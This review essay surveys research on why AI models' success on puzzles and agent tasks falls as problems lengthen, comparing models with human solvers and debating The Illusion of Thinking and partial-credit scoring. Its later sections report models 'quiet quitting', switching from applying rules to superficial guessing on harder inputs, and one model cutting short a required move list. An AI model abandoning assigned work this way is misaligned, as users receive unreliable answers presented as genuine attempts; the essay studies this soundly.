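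*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that, across 23,392 agent runs, success usually falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, against a prediction of 33%. The average over all ten models fell more slowly than predicted, from 76% to 51%, where the same calculation gives 34%. Averaging over models of unequal ability accounts for part of that gap. The formula is a useful first approximation, but real success rates can be higher or lower than it predicts.

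### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses when puzzles become large enough. The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change places by sliding or jumping forwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

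Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times and could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked the moves and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal. The models were the best available early that year, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with eight or more discs, even with a long reasoning trace. In the other puzzles, models failed on much shorter solutions. They failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and at Checker Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24.

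As puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, its reasoning traces became shorter, although it had plenty of tokens left. This effect was most pronounced in o3-mini. Models also failed at about the same number of discs in the Tower of Hanoi whether or not the prompt included a complete algorithm for solving it. Shojaee and colleagues had expected following an algorithm to be much easier than finding one, and concluded that the models struggled both to devise solutions and to carry out logical steps.

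Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied on 10 June with a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes three main objections:

- **Output length.** A Tower of Hanoi answer takes about ten tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not for 13. In someone else's replication, a model broke off its list of moves with a remark about not making the answer too long.
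- **Unsolvable puzzles.** With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. The study had counted these puzzles as failures.
- **Code answers.** Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were not many trials.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right. The one about length is weaker. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before they could have run out of tokens, though he suggests that they stopped early anyway. The code answers show that models can produce the method, but the program is a standard exercise of a few lines that a model could reproduce from memory. Writing it is also a different task from listing 32,767 moves without a mistake.

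Lawsen also noticed that the Blocksworld prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the marking accepted any valid one. Finding a valid plan is easy, but finding the shortest can be very hard, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder problem than the marking required.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, the copies struggled from four discs on and often made legal moves back and forth without progress.

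Short requests avoid a long output, but errors still accumulate. A solution with 255 moves has 255 chances to go wrong, whether the model writes it in one answer or in fifty. The short requests may also have made each move harder, because the model had to work out from the position alone how far into the solution it was.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the results were very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and nobody is separated from their agent. No such routine exists for five pairs and a boat for three, and few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is.

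In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs, but kept their conclusions. They pointed out that models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, and that the first wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi usually came long before the answer was near any length limit. With ten discs, it typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves. They rejected letting models answer with code because the programs probably exist in the training data and because they wanted to study how models reason without tools.

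They also repeated the algorithm test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no real improvement. But the two tests are not equivalent, because the Tower of Hanoi algorithm specifies every move, while the Checker Jumping algorithm is a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it faithfully has to work through many wrong moves as well as the solution.

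### Does a constant error rate fit the Tower of Hanoi results?

If errors accumulate at a constant rate, putting the algorithm in the prompt should make little difference to a model that has already learned the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably had, since it solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. Its failures on larger puzzles would then be mistakes in carrying out the method, which repeating the instructions would not prevent.

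Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one version of this explanation, which is that tokens are chosen partly at random, so a long answer gives a model many chances to pick a bad one. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off, so that it always took the most probable token. It did slightly worse, failing at eight discs, where it had solved 18% of puzzles with the randomness on. This shows that unlucky picks are not the main cause, but errors could still accumulate, because the most probable token can also be wrong. A model that makes the wrong choice in one situation out of a thousand will still fail most puzzles that involve several thousand situations.

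The position of the first error is a better test. If *p* is constant, the probability that the first error comes at move *m* is

*p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*).

The number of discs does not appear in this formula, so a solver should get about as far into a 12-disc puzzle as into a 10-disc one before it makes a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi suits this comparison especially well because the shortest solution for 12 discs begins by moving the top 10 to the third peg, and those first 1,023 moves are exactly the solution to the 10-disc puzzle.

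Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. Two single attempts could differ this much by chance, since a solver with *p* = 0.99 makes a mistake within the first 50 moves in 39% of its attempts and gets past move 100 in 37%. But Shojaee and colleagues made 25 attempts at each size, and they report that the first error typically came around move 100 with ten discs and around move 40 or 50 with eight. Luck is unlikely to explain differences that large between typical values.

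Success rates also fell too quickly for a constant *p*. Eight discs take twice as many moves as seven, so a success rate of 75% with seven discs should become about 56% with eight. Claude solved a little under 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none of the eight-disc ones. DeepSeek-R1's results are more consistent with the formula. It solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles, so the formula predicts a 3% success rate with nine discs, or less than one success in 25 attempts, and it had none.

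Claude, at least, was less reliable on larger puzzles even in the opening moves, although the moves themselves were the same. The shorter reasoning traces may be part of the reason, since a model that tracks the discs less carefully will make more mistakes per move. Accumulated errors would have caused a steep decline even without this drop in reliability, but a less steep one.

### The same puzzles in two formats

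The format of a puzzle can produce all-or-nothing results even when the answer is short. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) compared two formats used in linguistics competitions for school students. In a Rosetta Stone puzzle, the solver sees sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and must then translate new ones. Majmudar and colleagues turned these into matching puzzles by adding the answers to the list, shuffling the English sentences and asking the solver to match each sentence with its translation.

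GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 14 puzzles in both formats, for which the study lists individual scores. The two models together have 28 scores in each format:

| Score | Translation format | Matching format |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 |
| 1–49% | 0 | 5 |
| 50–99% | 23 | 1 |
| 100% | 5 | 16 |

Both columns cover the same models and languages, but nearly all the translation scores are partial, while the matching scores are nearly all at or near 0% or 100%. On one puzzle about word structure, Gemini scored 96% for translation and 0% for matching.

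One reason is that a one-to-one matching can't contain exactly one error. A wrong match uses up a translation that belongs to another sentence, so that sentence must be matched wrongly too. With 12 sentences, the best imperfect score is therefore 10 out of 12. In the translation format, by contrast, a solver can get one sentence wrong and all the others right.

This rule excludes only a single error, so it can't account for all the zeros. The lack of a starting point probably matters more. A translation puzzle supplies correct pairs to learn from, but a matching puzzle may supply none. The solver can then do little better than guess until it finds a starting point, such as a name that looks similar in both languages or a word that occurs equally often in both lists. After that, each correct match makes the others easier.

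The human results showed the same tendency. Two high-school students with competition experience attempted 16 other puzzles, each taking half in the matching format and half in the translation format. Their matching scores, averaged over pairs of puzzles, were 100% in five cases, 96% in one and 50% in two. One solved puzzle and one complete failure would average 50%. Their translation averages ranged from 81.5% to 100%. Two people are too few to support a general claim about human solvers, but their all-or-nothing scores are unlikely to have come from remembered answers, because the languages were chosen to be unfamiliar and the students had not seen the competition's puzzles before.

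The marking exaggerated the pattern for models, though probably only slightly. If a model listed its matches in alphabetical order, Majmudar and colleagues gave it zero, even if some matches happened to be right. Random matching gets one pair right on average, however many pairs there are, so without this rule an alphabetical answer to a 12-sentence puzzle would have scored about 8%.

### What does partial credit change?

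If whole-answer marking makes gradual changes look sudden, a finer score should make them look gradual again. Researchers have argued about this since 2023 in connection with "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from how researchers choose to score the models.

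One of their examples was addition. As Quanta Magazine reported, larger models predicted more of the digits correctly, so accuracy per digit improved gradually. Suppose a sum has five digits and a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95% as the model gets larger. The share of wholly correct sums rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. This is the *p*ⁿ formula again, with the length fixed and the reliability changing.

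The same effect occurs with any pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's underlying score improves smoothly but a test records only whether the score is above the pass mark. If most scores cross the pass mark at about the same time, the pass rate jumps.

A model's score can improve smoothly without the model getting better at the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to some of the scores used in this argument, including the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. A model that always favours option A in a multiple-choice test can improve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly over the options, even though it still ignores the question.

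Continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. On some tasks, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. As network size increased, the average score changed gradually because the proportion of successful networks did, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

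Logic puzzles show how strict marking and partial credit compare on the same answers. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, with which job, pet or hobby, and enters the results in a grid. Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, marked both whole grids and individual cells:

| Model and puzzle | Whole grids correct | Cells correct | Cells correct by guessing |
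|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 2 houses, 3 attributes | 36% | 70% | 50% |
| o3-mini, 4 houses, 5 attributes | 42% | 66% | 25% |

The last column is the score for assigning the jobs, pets and so on to houses at random. Partial credit raises both models' scores a lot, but some of that credit is luck. The 42% of grids that o3-mini solved account for 42 of its 66 points. The other 24 points come from the remaining 58% of grids, so it got about 41% of the cells right in those, which is better than guessing but not close to a full solution.

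If o3-mini had made its mistakes independently, 66% accuracy over 20 cells would have given it a perfect grid about once in 4,000 puzzles. It got 42 out of 100 entirely right. Its errors were concentrated in some of the puzzles, partly because a misplaced job or pet takes the place of another, as in the matching puzzles. The share of cells it got right in each puzzle had a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with 0.47 if every grid had been either entirely right or entirely wrong, so its results were closer to all-or-nothing than to a steady 66% even when marked cell by cell.

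## Is human problem solving graduated?

As problems get harder, the success rate of a group of people usually declines gradually. Each person may still start failing suddenly, because averaging people who fail at different levels of difficulty can produce a gradual decline. Studies of individuals have found both sudden and gradual changes, depending on the task and what the researchers measured. The contrast between all-or-nothing success in models and graduated success in people is therefore weaker than it first appears.

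### People and models on the same puzzles

In *AgentEscapeBench*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave people and sixteen language models the same set of text-based escape rooms. Each room contains tools, such as a program that unzips files or a calculator for very large numbers. The solver must work out from short descriptions which tools need output from other tools, run them in a workable order and submit the final result. In one room, a tool cleans up a password, the password opens a zip file, the file contains a map of a network, and the length of the shortest route through that network is used in two further calculations. Some tools stay hidden until the solver completes an earlier step. After a failed call, the solver learns which inputs were wrong and can try again.

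The measure of difficulty is the number of nodes (tools and items) in the room's dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. There were 60 puzzles at each of the four smaller sizes and 30 at the largest, which only three of the models attempted:

| Solver | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 15 nodes | 20 nodes | 25 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
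| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

Guo and colleagues contrast the gradual decline of people with the sharp decline of models, which they attribute to a failure to generalise beyond familiar kinds of task. But Claude Opus 4.6 also declined gradually. If it had a constant chance of failure per node (about 2%), its 90% success rate with 5 nodes would fall to 81%, 73%, 66% and 59% at the larger sizes, which is close to its actual results. A constant failure rate of 0.9% per node fits the human results about as well. It predicts 96%, 91%, 87%, 83% and 80%, all within four points of the actual figures. On these puzzles, people and Opus 4.6 differ mainly in how often they fail.

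Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate, by contrast, fell more than expected. It was 60% with 20 nodes and should have been about 53% with 25, but Gemini solved only 4 of the 30 largest puzzles (13%). A cap on the number of actions may explain some of this drop, because Gemini was already making about four times as many tool calls as necessary with 20 nodes.

Partial credit makes the drop much smaller. Guo and colleagues also recorded the share of nodes that each solver resolved correctly, and Gemini's share fell only from 82% to 74% between 20 and 25 nodes. Even if it resolved every node in the four puzzles it solved, it must have resolved about 70% of the nodes in the ones it failed. With 25 nodes, people resolved 86% and Opus 4.6 resolved 82%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4. Among the weaker models, MiniMax-M2 solved 5% of the 20-node puzzles but resolved 43% of their nodes.

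The most common failure was in passing results from one step to the next. With 5 nodes, most models took 77–90% of the inputs for later steps from the right earlier results. With 20 nodes, even the best model did so for only 53%. Reliability falls gradually, but success falls more steeply because each puzzle is marked as a whole.

The human figures come from one attempt at each puzzle by one randomly chosen person. They combine differences between people with differences between puzzles, so they can't show how any one person's success changes with difficulty. Guo and colleagues also report that each puzzle was solved by at least one person, so the puzzles people failed in these attempts were solved by someone else, or by the same person on another try.

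The gap between people and models is much larger in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, which introduces a test environment called Spatial-Gym. In its puzzles, modelled on the video game *The Witness*, the solver draws a line through a grid from start to finish while obeying rules such as passing through every dot or keeping stones of different colours apart. People solved 98% of these puzzles and the best model, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16%. All eight models were open-weight and most were fairly small, so the result is weak evidence about the leading commercial models. The step-by-step format also lowered GPT-OSS's score, which was 21.6% when it could write out the whole path at once.

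The 98% comes from *SPaRC*, an earlier study of the same puzzles by Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues (2025), who recruited six people in their twenties with a background in computer science. Three of them attempted each of 100 puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved if at least two succeeded. This rule raises the human score slightly. If each person independently solved 92% of the puzzles, at least two of the three would solve 98%. The models had only one attempt at each puzzle, but that difference can't explain a gap of 82 points.

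People's success hardly changed with difficulty. They solved every puzzle at the three lower levels and about 94% at the two highest, but their average solving time rose from 11 seconds at the lowest level to 132 at the highest. Similarly, the strongest models in Cheng and Ling's sliding-tile study solved every puzzle but made more and more unnecessary moves. By contrast, o4-mini's success rate fell from 48% at the lowest level to 20% at the next and about 1% at the two highest.

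### How averaging turns steps into a slope

Suppose 100 people attempt puzzles that take from 1 to 100 moves. Each person solves every puzzle up to a personal limit and none beyond it. One person's limit is 1 move, another's is 2, and so on up to 100. All 100 people can solve the 1-move puzzle, 75 can solve the 26-move puzzle, 50 can solve the 51-move puzzle, and one can solve the 100-move puzzle. The group's success rate falls in a straight line as the puzzles get longer, even though each person goes from solving every puzzle to solving none as soon as the puzzles exceed their limit.

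In general, if *L* is a person's limit, the share of the group that solves a puzzle of *n* moves is

P(*L* ≥ *n*).

The steepness of the group curve at any length shows only how many people have their limit there. A group of 100 identical people would produce the same averages if each had a 75% chance of solving a 26-move puzzle and a 50% chance of solving a 51-move puzzle. To tell the two groups apart, researchers have to test the same person many times at several levels of difficulty.

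A model sampled repeatedly is more like one person than a group of people, because the same trained network produces all its answers, even though they vary. Plotting one model against the average of many people therefore compares an individual with a population. Ord raised a similar possibility about the human results in METR's data.

Averaging can also make the decline in models' success look more gradual than it is for some of them. Guo and colleagues tested eleven models at all four of the smaller sizes, and their average success rate falls from 81% to 67%, 54% and then 32% as size increases. Some of the individual curves are much steeper. Kimi-K2.5, for example, drops 38 points between 15 and 20 nodes, from 70% to 32%, while the average drops 22 points.

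Repeated testing is harder with people than with models. A person gets tired, learns from earlier attempts and may remember the answer, whereas a model can start every attempt from the same state. Researchers can instead give a person new puzzles meant to be equally difficult, but two puzzles with the same number of moves may not be equally hard for that person.

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1956, when William Estes pointed out that an averaged learning curve does not reveal the shape of the individual curves behind it. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam examined records of individual animals in conditioning experiments, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal. Most of the animals began responding quite abruptly, but at different times, and averaging them produced most of the smoothness of the textbook learning curve.

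### Sudden learning and insight

Gordon Bower found a similar pattern in people in the early 1960s. His participants learned to pair items with responses, and he modelled each pair as either known or unknown. On this model, a learner who doesn't yet know a pair guesses, so accuracy on that pair stays at chance until the learner learns it all at once. Because people learn different pairs at different times, their average score still rises smoothly.

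A person might learn a single pair by rote, so sudden learning of that kind is weak evidence about problem solving. In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland studied how people learn a method. They screened out people with Sudoku experience and gave 271 participants a simplified Sudoku puzzle that asks for the digit in one highlighted cell. Participants completed a tutorial with one worked example, then 25 practice puzzles with explanations of their mistakes, and then 64 test puzzles.

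Each puzzle contains two digits that appear three times. One is the answer and the other is a decoy. This makes it possible to infer a participant's strategy from the mistakes:

- Someone who guesses any digit is right one time in nine.
- Someone who avoids the digits already in the highlighted row or column is right one time in six.
- Someone who picks one of the two common digits is right half the time.
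- Someone who makes the correct deduction is right every time, apart from slips.

Only 88 participants learned to solve the puzzles consistently during practice. The estimated share of these solvers using a successful strategy was 37% on the first practice puzzle, and about 90% of the subsequent increase had occurred by the tenth. This increase could have occurred because each person jumped from one strategy to a better one, or because each person gradually relied more on better strategies. Nam and McClelland compared these explanations and found that the solvers' answers were about 52 times as probable under the first as under the best version of the second.

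This is good evidence of sudden change, but the analysis covers only the third of participants who succeeded, and it sorts all their behaviour into four strategies. The model would not show someone gradually getting better at carrying out one of these strategies. Nam and McClelland acknowledge that some of the changes may have been very fast rather than instantaneous.

The solvers had learned more than a set of answers. Their accuracy did not fall when the answer and the decoy came from a new set of digits. It fell to 85% when the highlighted line changed from a row to a column, or the reverse, but soon recovered. They also took about 25% longer on the first 16 test puzzles, but this difference had almost disappeared by the end. Most of the solvers could explain a valid method, but few of the people who had only been choosing between the two common digits could. So a sudden jump in success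 can be the start of a general ability.

People can also solve a single problem suddenly. In 1987, Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people to rate at short intervals how close they felt to a solution. On algebra problems, the ratings rose gradually. On insight problems, which depend on seeing the problem in a new way, the ratings stayed low until shortly before the answer came. The ratings measure how close people felt, so someone could have been getting closer without noticing.

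Smith and Kounios addressed that weakness in 1996 by measuring performance. They interrupted people at different points in solving anagrams and made them respond immediately. If a solution builds up gradually, people should do somewhat better than chance shortly before they find it, but the study found little or no sign of such partial knowledge. The students in the matching-puzzle study by Majmudar and colleagues also tended to succeed or fail completely.

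These results show that human competence can be all-or-nothing in some of the ways that people have taken as a sign of retrieval in models. However, they concern sudden change during practice or within one attempt, so they don't establish how a person's success rate changes as problems get harder.

### Gradual change within a person

Other experiments show that effort and difficulty affect people by degrees. *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) used a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi. Three coloured balls sit on three pegs that hold one, two and three balls, and the solver has to move them one at a time into a target arrangement. The researchers collected solutions from 239 people, each of whom solved 39 of 117 problems whose shortest solutions took four to seven moves.

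Some participants had to plan the whole solution before making their first move, and they learned after each problem whether they had found the shortest one. The others only had to solve the problems. The first group spent about 11 seconds longer on the opening move and chose an optimal one 62% of the time, compared with 46% in the other group. Their solutions were also 1.16 moves shorter on average. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the instructions and feedback probably caused the improvement. The extra thinking made the plans somewhat better, as a graduated account would predict.

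Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict people's first moves and planning times with several computer planners. Some search until they find a complete solution, and others look a fixed number of moves ahead. The best overall match was a planner that keeps looking ahead until one opening move seems clearly better than the others, so it searches longer when the choice is close. No planner matched everyone, and the results suggest that people use a range of strategies.

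Results from the Tower of Hanoi are more mixed. Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, analysed results from 129 students unfamiliar with the puzzle. The students solved it with four discs and then with five, with 15 minutes for each. On a computer, all of them finished with four discs and 93% with five. When they had to imagine the discs and call out their moves, 91% finished with four and 63% with five. The fifth disc therefore lowered the completion rate by 7 percentage points on a computer and by 28 when the discs were imagined. Practice may have hidden some of the added difficulty, because the larger puzzle always came second.

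People working in their heads did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time in *The Illusion of Thinking*. People also had more help. The computer rejected illegal moves, and in the mental condition an experimenter pointed them out and occasionally let people look at the current position. For a model, a single illegal move would have made the whole answer count as a failure.

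Fansher and colleagues also measured partial progress. Students gained a point for each disc in the correct order on the last peg and lost one for each disc there in the wrong order, so a complete five-disc solution scored 5. In the mental condition, students averaged 2.90. Since 63% scored 5, the others must have averaged about −0.7. By this measure, the students who failed had typically made no progress, and human performance looks all-or-nothing.

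However, the measure misses a lot of progress. The shortest five-disc solution takes 31 moves, and after 15 of them the four smaller discs are on the middle peg while the last peg is empty. Someone at this point has made nearly half the moves but scores zero. Counting the moves still needed would be fairer. Partial credit shows gradual progress only if it rewards the intermediate steps a solver has to take.

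A more direct way to study planning is to estimate how far ahead people look. With *K* options at each of *N* steps, there are *K*ᴺ possible sequences, so four options at each of seven steps give 16,384. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues review how people cope with so many sequences. People ignore unpromising branches, break tasks into parts and limit how far ahead they search. In one fast-moving task, people preferred to look less far ahead or revise their plans less often, rather than evaluate each path less precisely.

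People also adjust their depth of planning to the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared participants' opening moves with those of planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead. At each depth from one to eight, the planner that best matched participants' moves was the one that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. The comparison pools many participants, so some may have searched more or less deeply than the best-fitting planner.

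Planning depth also varies with experience. Much of the evidence comes from four-in-a-row, a two-player game in which the first to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board wins. The game is simple to learn but has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, according to *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, which draws on nearly 11 million games played on a mobile app. In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to people's moves and found that planning depth increased with expertise. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a version of that model, with a search depth of about five, for players with hours of experience. It contrasts this with a much shallower model of how people think about games they have just encountered.

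The depth to which a person searches can increase gradually without producing a gradual success curve. Suppose someone always looks exactly five moves ahead, and each puzzle has a minimum depth needed to find the answer. This person solves every puzzle that requires a depth of five and none that requires six. As the person gains experience and looks further ahead, the drop from complete success to complete failure occurs at a greater required depth, but it is just as abrupt.

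If the person's depth varies between four, five and six with equal probability, the success rate falls gradually rather than abruptly, from 100% at a required depth of four to 67% at five, 33% at six and zero at seven. Such variation is plausible in people, whose attention and patience change from one attempt to the next. Success can also decline gradually, or not at all, if the task lets people recover from short-sighted choices. In the Tower of London, a solver who makes a poor first move can still reach the goal, usually with a few extra moves. Human planning may therefore look graduated partly because experiments with people often let them correct their mistakes.

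### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

Two solvers can have the same success curve and still fail on different problems. If models mostly retrieved answers while people worked them out, the two should often struggle with different problems, because a problem that is rare in training data need not be hard to solve. Several studies have compared people and models problem by problem.

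In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday causes and effects. One question asks whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. People answered 71% of the questions correctly, and their accuracy varied a great deal with details that should not matter. In a follow-up set, 79% gave the intended answer when coffee was on the table, but less than 1% did when it was stew.

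The models had similar difficulties. Gemma 4 12B, a small model with an accuracy of 61%, matched people most closely. Studdiford and Lupyan divided the questions into 22 groups by topic and form, and across these groups the model's results correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. The correlation was lower for individual questions. The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 (90% correct) and GPT-5.2 (87%), resembled people less because they avoided many human mistakes.

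People's errors were also fairly stable. In a second group of 70 people, those who had already got a question wrong once had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong again, so inattention and guessing can't fully explain the errors. To some extent, then, people are binary under repetition on these questions, since the same person tends to get a given question right every time or wrong every time.

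Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning depends heavily on pattern matching in people as well as in models. They argue that if uneven success on problems with the same structure showed that a system does not reason, it would show that people don't reason either. The coffee and stew results, however, seem to reflect a shared interpretation more than a failure to reason. An accuracy below 1%, where guessing would give 50%, suggests that nearly everyone understood the situation in the same unintended way, perhaps by assuming that someone turns on a stove to heat the stew. Everyday questions like these also require little planning, so the similarity between people and models may not extend to long puzzles.

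Predicting the output of a computer program is closer to planning because the solver has to follow a sequence of steps. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models on this task with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Each short program appeared in its original form and in four obfuscated forms, which had uninformative names, misleading names, rearranged control flow, or both uninformative names and rearranged control flow.

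Obfuscation reduced accuracy modestly, from 40% on the original programs to 31% on the most heavily obfuscated ones for students, and from 64% to 56% for the best model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Le and colleagues then used a rank correlation to compare how hard each item was for students and for models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was identical, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the three models without reasoning training.

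Reasoning models therefore share some of people's difficulties with code, although the correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but was right only 3–6% of the time. With so few correct answers, the correlation depends heavily on which items the model solved, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on the rest.

Other studies compare effort, measured by the length of a model's reasoning trace and the time a person takes. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) examined decisions about whether to remove offensive content. Across six models, a 1% longer trace was associated with a 0.09–0.28% longer human response time. At that rate, people would take about 6–21% longer on items with traces twice as long. Human response times therefore increase only slightly with trace length, and much of their variation has other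 causes.

Question length alone could produce a correlation between human response time and the number of reasoning tokens, because people need more time to read longer questions and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length in a study of abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most likely explanation. Item length correlated at 0.67 with human response time. After the researchers removed its effect, the number of reasoning tokens still correlated with human response time, and the correlation was highly significant for GPT-OSS 120B.

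*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between five reasoning models and people on visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks their training in long reasoning, showed no such relationship. People and reasoning models also differed in whether their longer attempts tended to succeed. As the title suggests, people may give up on a puzzle that is beyond them while a reasoning model keeps writing, so trouble would show up as a long trace in a model but could show up as a short attempt in a person.

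The path-drawing puzzles are an exception to the general pattern. People took 11 seconds on the easiest puzzles and about twelve times as long on the hardest. Kaesberg and colleagues found that the traces of QwQ 32B, an early reasoning model, were already long on the easiest puzzles, at about 14,400 tokens, and became slightly shorter on the hardest, at about 13,100. The model solved 21% of the easiest puzzles and none of the hardest.

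## What in a model's working or training could make it fail abruptly?

When only a fully correct answer counts, a small error rate causes more failures as problems get longer, but this doesn't explain every sudden drop. Gemini 3 Pro's success on tall Blocksworld towers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in the Tower of Hanoi both fell faster than a constant error rate per move would predict, so something else probably made the models less reliable on larger problems. They may do less work on hard problems, make further mistakes because of earlier ones, or lack an ability that larger problems require. The underlying cause may also be training that rewards only complete success.

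### Less working on harder problems

A model that applies a sound method to small problems and guesses on large ones will start to fail at the size where it switches. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a switch in a task with a known method. The model gets a grammar, a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and has to decide whether the rules can produce a particular string. Suppose S turns into A B, A into C D, and B into E F, and that C, D, E and F turn into 43, 51, 66 and 72 respectively. Starting from S, these rules can produce 43 51 66 72 but not 51 43 66 72.

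The 200 grammars in the test are random, so they are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. The largest have close to 500 branching rules like the first three above, and the strings have up to 50 symbols. A solver has to consider many ways of dividing up a string, and the work the standard method requires grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times as much work.

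Petty and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025. The best, o3, averaged 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%, while o4-mini averaged 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but their accuracy dropped quickly somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols. As the strings got longer, the models at first wrote more before answering, up to about a tenth of the token limit, and then wrote less.

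Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written working of the three GPT-4.1 models as attempts to apply the rules or guesses based on superficial features, such as the length of the string. The share of rule-based attempts began to fall at about the same string length at which the models began to write less working. The researchers call this "quiet quitting".

The researchers could observe the change of method only in the GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models. OpenAI hides the reasoning traces of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers inferred the change in those models from their falling token counts. Guessing may also have been a reasonable response to the largest problems. With 500 rules and 10 symbols, the standard method can take around half a million elementary steps, far more than these models could write out. Many strings need much less work, but the models may have written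 shorter working on some problems because those problems were out of reach, rather than failing because the working was short.

If reduced effort causes the failures, making a model work longer should prevent some of them. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on about 1,000 questions about choices that come up partway through long tasks. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised Luna's by 2.2. Both models also wrote the most on the group of questions they got wrong most often, which is the opposite of what Petty and colleagues found. However, the right choice in those questions depends on how the later work turns out, so the models may have lacked information they needed to benefit from extra thinking, whereas the solver of a planning puzzle has all the information from the start.

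*R-Horizon* (2025) gave models chains of problems in which later ones can depend on earlier answers. Some models stopped after solving only the first few, and the study concludes that current models do not adjust how much they think to the length of the task. But errors within individual problems also rose rapidly as the chains grew. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) tended to go wrong after 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, and one with 32 billion after 8,000 to 10,000. That looks more like a limit on how long each model can work reliably than a result of too little thinking.

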